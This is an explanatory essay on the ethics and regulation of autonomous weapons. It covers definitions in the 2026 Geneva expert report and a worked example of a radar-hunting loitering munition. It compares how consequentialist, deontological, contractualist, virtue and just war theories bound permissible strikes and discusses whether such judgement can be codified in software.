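# Ethical limits on the behaviour of autonomous weapons: what theories permit, how limits are formalised and how they are checked

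## What autonomous weapons are and what it means to limit their behaviour

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, identifies, selects and attacks targets without a human operator intervening. The person who launches it may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). For more than a decade, states have discussed how to regulate such weapons, and philosophers have debated their ethics for longer.

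Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treat the US Department of Defense's definition as typical: a system that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) uses nearly the same definition. Whether a weapon counts as autonomous therefore depends on what it does, whatever technology it contains. A remotely piloted drone that uses artificial intelligence is not autonomous if a person picks every target and fires every shot, while a landmine arguably is, even though it needs no computer. Lundgren and Wood note that the definition covers purely mechanical devices and many weapons that have existed for decades, including landmines, missile interceptors and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar emissions.

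A weapon that a human can switch off may still count as autonomous. The US definition expressly includes weapons whose operators can watch and override them. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) gives the example of a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in its area. A commander can turn it off, but the gun still selects and engages targets on its own, far faster than a supervisor could react.

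### Target profiles

A weapon's sensors return only readings, so somebody has to describe a target such as an enemy radar in terms of those readings: a band of radio frequencies, a pulse pattern, an outline in a camera image. This description is the target profile. Moyes (2019), in *‘Target profiles’ as a basis for rules*, defines it as the set of conditions under which a system will apply force. Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021), in *Article 36 Podcast episode 2*, speak of sensor patterns that are "supposed to match" an intended target. A profile can also match things that are not intended targets. For example, the profile of a simple landmine is pressure above a certain weight, which a farmer or a cow can meet as well as a soldier.

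People therefore do a good deal of the targeting before launch. They choose the criteria for a category of targets, build the profile and set how confident a match must be, as the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* points out. But in an autonomous attack, sensor processing, not a person, determines which object the weapon hits and exactly when and where. *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation* (2023), from the Stop Killer Robots campaign coalition, treats this feature as central.

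The law of war prohibits attacks with weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective. Lawyers disagree about whether a target profile is precise enough to meet this requirement. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2023), some experts would count a whole class of targets as a "specific" objective, and others would not.

### The Geneva wording

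The main diplomatic forum is a group of governmental experts (GGE) that meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that also covers mines and blinding lasers. Its subject is *lethal* autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, provisionally characterises such a system as weaponry and technical parts that work together and can find, choose and attack a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if a human sets the parameters of its targets, or if someone can use it without killing, for instance to destroy objects. States may later revise the description or exclude certain types of system.

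In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) urged states not to weaken the draft paragraph or reduce its scope, but they changed it. The characterisation is now in paragraph 25 of the experts' final report, which UNODA, the UN disarmament office, lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. As Lundgren and Wood quote it, the paragraph describes systems "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" and of doing so "in a way that results in loss of life", again "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Loss of life, which the December text mentioned in a side remark, is now in the main sentence.

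How much this narrows the definition depends on how "capable of" is read. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, said before the adoption that the group understood "is capable of" to govern everything after it, including the manner of engagement. Neither the purpose of the design nor the system's primary function matters, and the group had considered but not adopted proposals framed in those terms. So a drone built to destroy equipment falls under the paragraph if it is capable of killing the people beside the equipment.

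The chair also said that the phrase "specific group of targets" in the paragraph refers to a grouping that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they name only a class of targets, and the system determines which members to engage, the system remains within the characterisation. These two understandings do not fit together perfectly, because a missile that can hunt tanks by itself keeps that capability when an operator fires it at one known column. If the phrase is meant to exclude such an attack, classification depends partly on use after all.

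Critics object to the definition for opposite reasons. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the definition appeared to have been watered down, and cites a complaint by the rights group Stop Killer Robots that the last hours of talks had substantially diluted the text. Lundgren and Wood think the definition is far too broad, because a weapon meant only for equipment can kill when debris lands on a town. Theirs is the stronger argument on the chair's reading, since almost any explosive weapon can kill, but that reading is a recorded understanding and not part of the paragraph. Turkey put on record that it regards the characterisation as merely descriptive and open to later revision.

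Lundgren and Wood also object to capability tests in general because the word "can", taken strictly, excludes a weapon from the definition whenever it is broken. They would add "if properly functioning", and they argue that architecture and intended functions should count. The chair said only that what matters is what a system is capable of doing. Under a test of purpose, a manufacturer could escape the definition by declaring that it built the weapon to destroy equipment. A definition based on what a system is capable of when it works could avoid both problems.

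The report is not binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the treaty's review conference in November 2026 agreed only to two more years of work on an instrument, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The report also focuses on law. The December text had asked for "due regard for ethical considerations", but according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version omits the reference to ethics.

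### Why definitions differ

Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, collected twelve definitions from states and international organisations. The British definition, since replaced, required a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". No existing machine met that standard, so the United Kingdom could say that it had no such weapons and planned none while remaining free to develop increasingly autonomous weapons. China's 2018 definition required, among other things, that nobody can terminate the device once started and that it kills regardless of conditions and targets. Such a weapon is indiscriminate and therefore already unlawful, so a state gives up very little by supporting a ban on it.

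Politics is thus one reason for the disagreement, and Taddeo and Blanchard quote a UN research institute's prediction that each side would seek a definition to suit its aims. Lundgren and Wood also point out that people need definitions for different purposes. A broad definition suits a debate about basic norms, but an engineer or a weapons reviewer needs a narrower one. Even so, the choice of definition can settle what looks like a question of fact. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), which describes weapons that use sensor suites and computer algorithms, calls them "not yet in widespread development". That statement would seem very odd under a definition that includes landmines.

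### The radar case

Suppose a commander wants to destroy an enemy's mobile air-defence radars. She sends a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it, to search a 10 km by 10 km area for two hours. Its target profile is the radio signal of that type of radar, and nobody will approve the individual strike.

In those 100 square kilometres, a civilian weather radar is also transmitting, one military radar has a crew who may surrender, and another is parked close to a clinic.

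The munition is an autonomous weapon under the US definition. It also fits the Geneva characterisation, as the chair explained it, because the commander has named a class of objects rather than particular vehicles and the warhead can kill a crew. It would not have met the old British definition.

Limits on this weapon can take three forms. Some apply to what the machine does. Its software might block attacks on any target within a set distance of the clinic's coordinates. A more ambitious version is an "ethical governor", a component that blocks a proposed lethal action unless it satisfies coded legal and ethical constraints. Other limits apply to how people use the machine. The commander could draw the search area so that the clinic lies outside it, or wait until the weather radar stops transmitting. The most drastic limits rule out the weapon itself or a whole category of its use. If no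 such munition can recognise a surrender, a state might decide never to build one, or might build it but never use it against crewed radars.

These limits can partly replace one another. A crude machine may be acceptable in an empty desert, because restricting where it operates makes up for what its software cannot do. Diplomats also combine limits in what they call the two-tier approach, which prohibits some systems and regulates the rest. The tiers are not equally secure. In December 2025 the rolling text still provided that states shall refrain from manufacturing or acquiring systems that cannot comply with the law. In September 2026 the chair removed a paragraph whose "shall" some delegations rejected as treaty language. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Austria regrets the loss of a paragraph on "manufacturing and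 other issues", evidently the same one.

### The permissible set and the coded set

Every limit presupposes some view of what the weapon ought not to do. The *permissible set*, P, contains all the actions that the people responsible may morally let the weapon perform in a given situation. P is defined by what people may let the weapon do because the rolling text affirms that the law of war places obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines", and most moral philosophers would agree that a drone has no duties.

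The *coded set*, C, contains the actions that the weapon's programmed limits allow. Each of the two sets can contain actions that the other lacks. Suppose the only programmed limit is "strike whatever matches the profile inside the search area".

| What is in the area | Is a strike in P? | Is a strike in C? |
|---|---|---|
| A military radar, transmitting, with no civilians nearby | Yes, if the war effort it serves is a legitimate target | Yes |
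| The weather radar, with a signal close enough to match | No | Yes |
| A military radar with its surrendered crew beside it | No, on most views | Yes |
| The military radar near the clinic | Depends on the expected harm and on what the strike would achieve | Yes |
| A military radar that has stopped transmitting | Often yes | No |

A weapon's limits rule out wrongful strikes when C ⊆ P, that is, when every action they let through is morally allowed. Actions in C but outside P are wrongs that the program permits, such as the strike on the weather radar, while those in P but outside C are legitimate actions that it blocks. A weapon that never fires satisfies C ⊆ P, provided that holding fire is always morally allowed, so the limits on a useful weapon must also let through a fair part of P.

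Drawing the two sets is complicated because the program works on sensor readings, whereas the moral description of an action usually mentions facts, such as that the crew have surrendered or that the building is a clinic. Two situations can produce identical readings but differ in what is allowed. Philosophers also dispute whether permissibility depends on the facts themselves or on the evidence available to whoever acts, and the answer matters a great deal for a machine that has only its readings.

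Limiting a weapon's behaviour raises three separate questions: what belongs to P, whether anyone can write it down precisely enough for a machine, and whether anyone can check that the machine follows what they wrote. Answering one does not answer the others. Nearly everyone agrees that it is wrong to kill a crew who have surrendered, yet it is hard to define surrender in terms of the signals a radio receiver picks up. A team could write an excellent rule for recognising white flags and still have no good evidence that the camera will detect one in fog.

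### The vocabulary of permission

Disputes about P use terms from both moral philosophy and law. *Consequentialism* is the family of views on which the rightness of an action depends on how good its outcome is compared with the alternatives. A consequentialist considering the radar near the clinic would weigh the patients at risk against, among other things, the aircrews whom the radar might help to shoot down. Many others accept *side constraints*, moral limits that no one may cross merely because doing so would produce a better outcome. If there is a side constraint against killing people who have surrendered, killing the crew is wrong even when it would save somewhat more lives.

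*Just war theory* is the tradition of moral thought about when and how war may be fought. *International humanitarian law*, or IHL, is the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. The two overlap heavily, but an act can be lawful and still morally wrong.

Three requirements recur in both. *Distinction* requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives, so the civilian weather radar is off limits. *Proportionality* forbids attacks expected to harm civilians excessively in relation to the anticipated military advantage. It applies to the clinic, which the commander does not aim at but may damage. *Necessity*, in the ethical sense, requires her to use no more harmful a means than her legitimate aim needs. If she could protect her aircraft just as well by jamming the target radar for two hours, an ethicist will ask why she has to blow it up. Military lawyers use the same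 word for a more permissive idea.

*Rules of engagement* are a military's own orders on when and how its units may use force, and they are usually stricter than the law. The commander's superiors might forbid every strike near a clinic, including some that the law would allow. A programmer who follows that order will deliberately make the coded set of permitted actions smaller than the law requires.

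## What the main ethical theories would allow such a weapon to do

Moral theories differ on which strikes belong to the permissible set P and on which facts are relevant to deciding this. Depending on the theory, the relevant facts concern outcomes, the rights of the people in the target area, the commander's character or the war she is fighting.

The radar near the clinic is the best case for comparing the theories, and the numbers here are invented. Three soldiers operate the radar, and a strike would certainly kill them. The clinic has 40 patients, and the strike would expose each to a 0.5 per cent risk of death. If the radar keeps running, ten airmen each face a 10 per cent risk of death.

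### Five theories and one radar

A consequentialist adds up the expected deaths. The strike is expected to kill the three operators and 0.2 patients (40 × 0.005), or 3.2 people, and to save one airman (10 × 0.1). If every life counts equally, the strike is wrong unless it does some further good, such as shortening the war. Otherwise, striking the isolated military radar would also be wrong if it had a crew of three, although most people think that soldiers may kill several enemies to save one comrade. A consequentialist must therefore estimate how much one radar affects the outcome of the war and how good that outcome would be, which no munition can do. *Rule consequentialists* avoid part of the problem by asking which rules would have the best results if people generally followed them. People then make the estimates in advance and the machine only applies the rule, even where the rule fits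 the case badly.

A believer in side constraints starts with what nobody may do to the people in the area. Immanuel Kant's version is that we must treat people as ends in themselves and never merely as means. The philosopher Thomas Nagel applied a similar idea to war in a 1972 essay. *Robot warfare* (Madock, 2024) quotes him as calling war and aggression "relations between persons", so hostility towards someone has to be justified by facts about that person. The radar operators are helping to shoot down aircraft, which justifies hostility towards them until they surrender. No such fact applies to the patients or the staff of the weather station. The constraint is harder to apply when an attack only risks killing a protected person. If it forbids any such risk, the munition may never fire. If it allows small risks, the theory needs a threshold of certainty, which the constraint itself does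 not supply.

*Contractualists* ask whether anyone affected could reasonably reject the principle behind an action. In the usual version, they compare individuals' complaints one by one rather than adding them up. Each airman faces a 10 per cent risk without the strike and each patient a 0.5 per cent risk with it, so the airmen have the larger complaint. If the clinic were a hospital with 400 patients at the same risk, expected patient deaths would rise to 2, twice the number of airmen saved, but the contractualist comparison would not change. The patients can still object that the strike imposes risk on them for other people's benefit. The operators, who face certain death, have the largest complaint, unless something about their role removes it.

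Simpson and Müller (2016) use this way of thinking to defend autonomous weapons without relying on total harms and benefits. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, they argue that the crucial question is whether the technology redistributes risk fairly, and that some "killer robots" will do so. They note that earlier defenders had argued on consequentialist grounds.

*Virtue ethics* judges actions by what a person of good character would do. The munition has no character, so the theory applies to the people who build and send it. A just and careful commander would find out about the clinic and the weather radar before launch, and would hesitate to send the weapon against a crew if it cannot recognise surrender. Engineers could train a machine to imitate admired officers, but it would copy their decisions without their concern for the people affected. Admired officers also disagree about hard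 cases, so somebody would still have to choose which of them the machine should follow.

Just war theory has separate principles for going to war and for conduct within it. *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum* (Blanchard and Taddeo, 2022) lists four conditions for going to war: a just cause, a legitimate authority, harm in proportion to the goals, and the exhaustion of alternatives. The principles for conduct within a war are distinction, proportionality and necessity. Under these principles, the isolated radar is a legitimate target, while the case of the radar near the clinic depends on whether 0.2 expected patient deaths are proportionate to the protection of the aircraft.

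| Theory | Criterion | Verdict on the radar case | What the machine would have to compute | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | The best expected outcome | Strike only if the benefit to the war is large enough to outweigh the deaths, including those of the crew | The effect of each strike on the whole war | Nobody can estimate this well |
| Side constraints, including Kantian views | No violation of anyone's rights, even for a better outcome | Never strike the surrendered crew or the weather radar; crews in action may be legitimate targets | Who is doing what, and whether they have stopped | How to treat small risks of a violation |
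| Contractualism | Principles that nobody affected could reasonably reject | The clinic strike may be allowed if it shares out risk fairly | The risk to each person, with and without the strike | Why the crew's complaint does not win |
| Virtue ethics | What a person of good character would do | Depends on the care with which the commander plans the attack | Nothing directly; it could only imitate good people | No clear boundary for P |
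| Just war theory | Just resort to war; distinction, proportionality and necessity within it | Strike the isolated radar; the clinic strike depends on proportionality | The status of each target, the expected civilian harm and the military value | Whether the justice of the war changes what its soldiers may do |

All five theories give some reason to spare the surrendered crew and the weather radar. Consequentialism does so only because strikes on such targets usually have bad effects, so it could allow exceptions.

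### Arkin's argument from better conduct

The best-known consequentialist argument for these weapons comes from the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who also designed software for restraining them. Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Human soldiers violate the laws of war, and it is unrealistic to expect otherwise.
2. Many violations come from fear, anger and other weaknesses that machines need not have.
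3. Machines could therefore eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do.
4. If they did, fewer noncombatants would die, so the technology is worth pursuing.

He bases the claim about soldiers on a 2006 report from the US Army Surgeon General's Office on the mental health and battlefield ethics of troops in Iraq. About 10 per cent of soldiers and marines said they had mistreated noncombatants, meaning they had damaged property or hit or kicked someone unnecessarily. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and 17 per cent thought all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or to get important information. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed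 an innocent noncombatant. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated noncombatants as those with low levels.

These figures are troubling, but most concern attitudes, and the figure for mistreatment includes both kicks and property damage. None is a rate of unlawful killing, which an autonomous weapon would have to improve on.

Arkin expects machines to do better partly because a robot does not need to protect itself. When it is unsure of a target, it can wait, or approach at the risk of its own destruction. He also expects robots to have better sensors, use more information faster, and be free from anger. A machine could also avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already expect. Arkin says this is thought to have contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots working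 beside soldiers could also report violations they observe.

This supports the claim that machines *could* do better, and Arkin claims little more. He says it is too early to tell whether the project will succeed, and he lists distinguishing combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems" that remain. His conclusion is also about research. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) makes a similarly modest claim. It argues against a ban, but not that the weapons should be used, all things considered.

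#### Is the average soldier the right baseline?

A machine can commit fewer violations than the average for soldiers and still be worse than most of them. Suppose that 10 soldiers in every 100 commit one violation each during a tour and the other 90 commit none. The average is 0.1 violations per soldier, so a machine with a rate of 0.09 is better than the average but worse than 90 of the 100 soldiers. Machines that run the same software may also make the same errors together, because if one munition misidentifies a weather radar, the rest probably will too.

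The choice of comparison matters even more. Blanchard and Taddeo recall that advocates of drones used to place them on a historical trend line that often began with the Second World War, when the Allies intentionally targeted civilians. Almost any precise weapon looks good beside that. In the radar case, the alternative to the munition might be the same munition with a remote operator approving each strike, not an angry infantryman. The operator would not be in danger and could use the same sensors and data, so several of the advantages Arkin claims would disappear. Arkin has a partial reply, as he cites abuses of remotely piloted aircraft and the "numbed killing" that distance makes possible. But a survey of ground troops in Iraq cannot show whether removing the operator's approval would prevent more wrongs than it caused.

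*Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* proposes asking whether a system is reliable for a particular task when a particular user employs it, which is a better question than simply whether it is reliable. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) defends the weapons and objects to the standard to which critics hold them. The objection is fair against anyone who demands perfection only from machines, but it does not show that the average soldier is the right standard for these weapons.

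#### Does a lower rate justify each wrong?

An autonomous weapon with a lower error rate can still cause more wrongful strikes if it is used more often. If 4 in 100 human-approved strikes are wrongful but only 2 in 100 autonomous ones are, and the weapon is so cheap and safe for its owners that they carry out 300 strikes instead of 100, the number of wrongful strikes rises from 4 to 6. Some critics extend this argument to whole wars and say that autonomous weapons will make war more frequent. Blanchard and Taddeo doubt that anyone can calculate such effects across a series of future wars, but a commander can at least count her own strikes.

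Even if total deaths fall, the victims may be different people. Someone whom the munition kills by mistake might have survived under human control, and the lower total does not justify her death to her family unless they already accept that only totals matter. Still, a single accident does not make a weapon impermissible. Simpson and Müller argue that the tolerance for lethal malfunctions need not be strict, though their argument depends on a claim about when people may impose risks on others, which they admit is not wholly uncontroversial. The argument works for accidents that remain after reasonable precautions, but it is much weaker for a strike that the coded set allows by design. If the engineers know that the target profile matches a common type of weather radar and leave it unchanged, a low error rate elsewhere does not excuse them.

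Some objections do not depend on error rates. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins (2020), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, call an objection "deontological" if it would count against the weapons even when they achieved a just cause with the fewest casualties on every side. Madock imagines that states agree to fight only with machines, in a zone without civilians, and that the loser accepts the outcome. He thinks this war must be permissible because no one dies, but that the best-known deontological objections would still condemn it, which he considers absurd. However, most of those objections concern machines killing people, so they do not seem to apply to a war with no people to kill. His example counts against a ban on the machines themselves, but not against a ban on using them against human beings.

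### Do soldiers on both sides have the same permissions?

Defenders of just war theory disagree about who may kill whom, which complicates using the theory as the source for P, even though the law of war has its roots there.

Michael Walzer gave the traditional answer in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). Barry and Christie explain in *The Moral Equality of Combatants* that, on his view, everyone starts with a right not to be attacked. A soldier gives up this right by allowing himself to be made "into a dangerous man", and in return gains a licence to kill enemy soldiers. He is not responsible for the justice of the war, because he fights for a political community and the decision to go to war was not his. So soldiers on both sides have the same permissions as long as they fight by the rules. A soldier who has lost the right not to be attacked still has the right to fight back, so two enemy soldiers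 can each be allowed to kill the other.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan's central claim in *The Ethics of Killing in War* (2004) is that posing a threat does not by itself make a person liable to attack. If a police officer can stop a murderer only by shooting him, she threatens his life, but he does not gain a right to shoot her in self-defence. Soldiers who resist an aggressor are in the officer's position. McMahan calls those who fight in a just war "just combatants" and those who fight in an unjust one "unjust combatants". On his view, people become liable to attack through moral responsibility for a threat of unjust harm, and just combatants who fight by just means have no such responsibility.

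A further argument rests on proportionality, which requires soldiers to weigh harm against some good, usually measured by its contribution to victory. If the cause is unjust, though, victory is probably bad, so there is almost no good to weigh against the harm unless the strike prevents a wrong by the other side.

Defenders of equality can reply that soldiers accept the risk. Thomas Hurka argues that volunteers on both sides freely take on a status in which they may permissibly be killed. Yitzhak Benbaji compares them to boxers, who waive their right not to be hit when they enter the ring. But conscripts did not enter freely, and people defending their homes had little choice about fighting. McMahan himself states the traditional doctrine as the claim that the injustice of a war is not on its own a reason to think that a combatant in it acts wrongly. The combatant may still act wrongly for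 other reasons, such as hatred of the enemy.

The two theories give different permissible sets for the same munition:

| Strike | Walzer | McMahan |
|---|---|---|
| By the side with a just cause, on a crewed radar away from civilians | In P | In P, if the crew share responsibility for the unjust threat |
| By the side without a just cause, on the same kind of radar | In P | Not in P |
| By the side without a just cause, on a radar about to direct a missile at an airliner | In P | In P, because the strike prevents a wrong |
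| By either side, on a surrendered crew | Not in P | Not in P |

The first two rows describe identical sensor readings. McMahan distinguishes them by whether the commander is fighting a just war, which no sensor can detect. A programmer could add a setting for "our cause is just", but the state that owns the weapon would choose its value, and nearly every state believes its own cause is just. The requirement would therefore do nothing as a limit in the software, though it can restrain people who are deciding whether to fight or to send the munition at all.

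Walzer's and McMahan's theories can each be stated consistently, but both have awkward consequences, and anyone implementing "just war theory" has to choose between them. Walzer agrees that a bank robber who shoots a guard cannot plead self-defence, so he has to explain why an invading soldier can. He appeals to the pressures on soldiers to obey, but pressure looks more like an excuse than a permission. McMahan has to tell soldiers to follow a standard that many of them cannot apply, and he and other critics of equality between combatants accept that the law may have good reasons to treat both sides alike.

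Barry and Christie defend a middle view on which soldiers who are not culpable are not liable to attack, even if their cause is unjust. On this view, a conscript at the radar who had every reason to trust his government would keep his right not to be attacked, and even the just side would need some other justification for killing him. Dill and Shue, in *Limiting the Killing in War*, point out that Walzer and McMahan both assume that the rules of war are explained by whether individuals keep or lose their rights. Someone who rejects that assumption could defend equal rules for both sides simply because they limit killing.

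### Can a soldier's permission pass to a machine?

Skerker and colleagues accept equality between soldiers for the sake of argument. On their account, soldiers on each side give up a right not to be targeted, in a reciprocal arrangement that lets both serve their own communities. Soldiers give up this right only to others who can hold duties, because a permission is something its holder may decide not to use. Holding duties requires understanding them as moral rules, which takes some grasp of the value of a human life. People get that grasp from having projects of their own and knowing that they will die. A machine has neither, so they conclude that it cannot receive permission to target soldiers.

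The officer who launches the weapon cannot pass on her own permission either, just as an accountant may read a client's confidential papers but may not send them to another firm for assessment. If the argument succeeds, a machine that selects only lawful targets still wrongs every soldier it kills. The argument does not apply to strikes on empty equipment. The philosophers concede that a machine might make fewer factual and practical mistakes than a soldier, and they do not claim that their objection outweighs every benefit.

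The argument is weakest in its claim that the machine, and not the officer, does the targeting. Skerker and colleagues grant that a sufficiently simple weapon is only the means by which its user kills. The radar munition, which compares a signal with a stored pattern, may well be that simple. In that case the argument permits it but rules out a more sophisticated model that can also recognise surrender, even though a radar operator would surely rather face the more sophisticated one. *Robots and respect*, by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, acknowledges that the strongest version of its own argument also succeeds only if the robot itself does the killing. If the weapon is merely a tool, Sparrow thinks the charge of disrespect rests on social convention, though he believes this is still enough to justify a ban. A later section discusses dignity as a ground for a ban.

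### Why a machine's permissions may be narrower

Even if a commander may send a machine to kill, she might not be entitled to let it do everything a soldier could do in its place. A soldier may give some priority to his own life. If a figure steps out of the radar vehicle holding what may be a launcher, he does not have to wait until he is certain, because waiting could kill him. The munition has no life to lose. If it is destroyed, its owners lose money and perhaps a military opportunity, but neither loss is as strong a reason to shoot at someone who may be surrendering. Some actions that are permissible for the soldier are therefore impermissible for the machine.

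The reduction removes only the permission that comes from self-preservation. If the machine is escorting a convoy, the people in the convoy still have lives to defend, and losing the machine could leave them exposed.

Some philosophers offer a second argument for stricter rules, based on excuses. We often blame soldiers who kill innocent people less, or not at all, if they acted from terror, under threats or in ignorance that was not their fault. Nobody can excuse a robot in this way, so these philosophers infer that the principles for machines must be much more restrictive. This inference needs care, because an excuse applies to an act that was wrong. A frightened soldier who shoots a man with raised hands acts outside P even if we excuse him, so removing the excuse does not make P smaller. It does change what we may say about the people responsible. Engineers write targeting rules with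 time to think and nobody shooting at them, so they cannot plead fear when a machine repeats a frightened soldier's mistakes.

Another argument would make the machine's set larger. Part of what is wrong with some killings seems to lie in the killer, who uses another person as a mere means or breaches a duty. A machine has no duties and perhaps no attitudes towards its victims. If those features make an act wrong, a robot might seem permitted to do what a person may not, and its victim would merely have suffered bad luck, like someone struck by lightning. Anyone who wanted a killing done could then use a robot to get around the prohibition. Defining P by what *people* may let the weapon do blocks this argument, since the commander has duties and her victims have rights against her. A rule that refers only to the victims, such as "never kill civilians", also avoids the problem, because it applies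 whatever is going on inside the machine.

### Acting when the theories disagree

A state that wants to set limits now cannot wait for philosophers to agree, so one cautious approach is to let the weapon do only what every credible theory permits. If P₁, P₂, …, Pₙ are the sets of actions the theories permit, the coded set of permitted actions must, under this approach, lie inside their intersection, P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ.

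The main ethical theories would probably all allow an autonomous weapon to strike a transmitting military radar with nobody in or near it, if the cause is just and the strike does some good. They may not all allow it to strike a crewed radar, because Skerker and colleagues give a reason to exclude such strikes if the machine counts as doing the targeting. If the state may be on the unjust side, McMahan's view rules out nearly everything the weapon could do, since even destroying empty equipment helps an unjust war. Pacifism would rule out the rest, though whether it counts as a credible theory is itself a moral question.

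Sometimes no option is acceptable under every theory. Suppose only an autonomous strike on a radar with a crew of three can save ten airmen. A strict consequentialist who counts only these lives says holding fire is wrong, because ten deaths are worse than three. Someone who thinks a machine may not kill says the strike is wrong. Even a weapon that never fires would therefore fail a test that requires its behaviour to be acceptable under both views.

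The other response is to weight each theory by the decision-maker's credence in it, meaning how confident she is that it is correct. If she has credence pᵢ in theory i, and vᵢ(a) is the value of action a according to that theory, she chooses the action with the highest total p₁v₁(a) + … + pₙvₙ(a). Suppose she has 60 per cent credence in consequentialism and 40 per cent in a side-constraint theory. Compared with holding fire, a strike has a value of +2 under the first theory and −w under the second. She should strike if 0.6 × 2 is greater than 0.4 × w, that is, if w is less than 3.

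The result depends on w, and neither theory supplies it. The consequentialist counts something like lives saved, whereas the other theory implies only that the strike would violate a right. To put both on a common scale, she must decide how many lives one violation is worth, which is what the theories disagree about. An absolute constraint makes w infinite, so even the slightest credence in it forbids the strike, however many lives the strike would save. She could instead follow whichever theory she finds most credible, which needs no common scale, but then a theory with 51 per cent of her credence settles the decision, even when the strike is an atrocity according to the other.

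People would have to use either method to choose limits before launch, because the munition's readings give no evidence about how credible a moral theory is. Unlike the other method, the intersection doesn't require them to weigh lives against rights. For a state confident that its cause is just, it suggests a fairly definite limit, which is to attack radars only when nobody is inside or nearby. The munition in the example could not follow that limit on its own, because a crewed radar and an empty one can transmit the same signal.

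## Whether moral judgement in war can be written as rules

A programmer who wrote the rule "Attack radars only when nobody is inside or nearby" would have to decide whether "nearby" covers a soldier asleep 300 metres away, or a shepherd whose path will take him past the radar in two minutes. A good officer could answer most such questions as they came up, without a list of answers. The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and B. J. Strawser argued in 2015 that nobody could write such a list, and that a programmed weapon therefore cannot do what the officer does.

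Their *anti-codifiability argument* runs as follows:

1. Nobody can capture moral judgement in a list of rules.
2. A machine can only follow such a list.
3. So a machine cannot replicate moral judgement.

Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015) notes that the conclusion that nobody should use autonomous weapons needs further premises. The main one, which Purves and his co-authors take from just war theory, is that whoever acts in war must be capable of moral judgement. They think the argument gives a strong reason against letting machines make life-or-death decisions, but they do not want an absolute ban, since a large enough moral advantage could outweigh that reason. They also think the reason would apply to every future machine, unlike an objection to poor cameras, which better cameras would resolve.

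### McDowell's exceptions and Dancy's reversals

The first premise draws heavily on the philosopher John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that however subtle a moral code is, cases will turn up in which applying it mechanically seems wrong. Suppose the commander's rule is to strike any military radar more than 500 metres from the clinic. Then villagers take cover from shelling in a ditch beside a radar 2 km away, so she adds an exception for radars with people beside them. The people beside the next radar are soldiers loading missiles, so she limits the exception to civilians. At the third radar, the soldiers are holding a captured pilot, whom the exception no longer covers. She recognises each exception when she sees it, but she can't work out the next one from the rules she has written so far.

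Jonathan Dancy goes further in his *particularism*, denying that moral judgement depends on general principles at all, because a feature that counts for an act in one case may count against it in another. A radar's transmission usually counts in favour of striking the radar, which is probably helping to shoot at aircraft. But if the two sides have agreed a local truce and the crew have switched the radar on to guide an evacuation flight through cloud, the transmission is one of the best reasons not to strike.

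A defender of principles can answer that the purpose of the transmission is what mattered, and that helping to shoot down our aircraft always counts in favour of a strike. A particularist will look for a case in which even that reason counts against a strike, perhaps because the aircraft are on their way to bomb a town. Philosophers have not settled this dispute, and neither position helps the programmer much, because a radio receiver can detect a transmission but not its purpose.

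Some philosophers who believe in moral principles also doubt that rules are enough. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, thought human affairs were too complicated for rules of conduct without exceptions. W. D. Ross, who listed several basic duties, thought that someone whose duties conflict has to study the situation and form an opinion about which duty is weightier. If a person needs judgement to apply the rules, a machine that has only the rules lacks the judgement needed to apply them.

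### The rules that war already has

War already has written rules, which soldiers learn from treaties, manuals and rules of engagement. *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* (Bellaby, 2021) describes Arkin's proposal that software could use the same sources. Some of these rules, such as a ban on striking listed coordinates, are easy to write for a machine, but others require judgement. The law forbids "excessive" civilian harm and requires "feasible" precautions, and nobody has reduced those words to a formula.

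*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020), a survey of attempts to program ethics, concludes that no known ethical governor could work out whether a response is proportional. Bellaby thinks even the extensive law derived from just war theory is arguably not detailed enough. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) adds that lawyers designed these frameworks with human capacities and limitations in mind. The written law therefore shows that people can codify part of moral judgement in war, but not that they can codify all of it.

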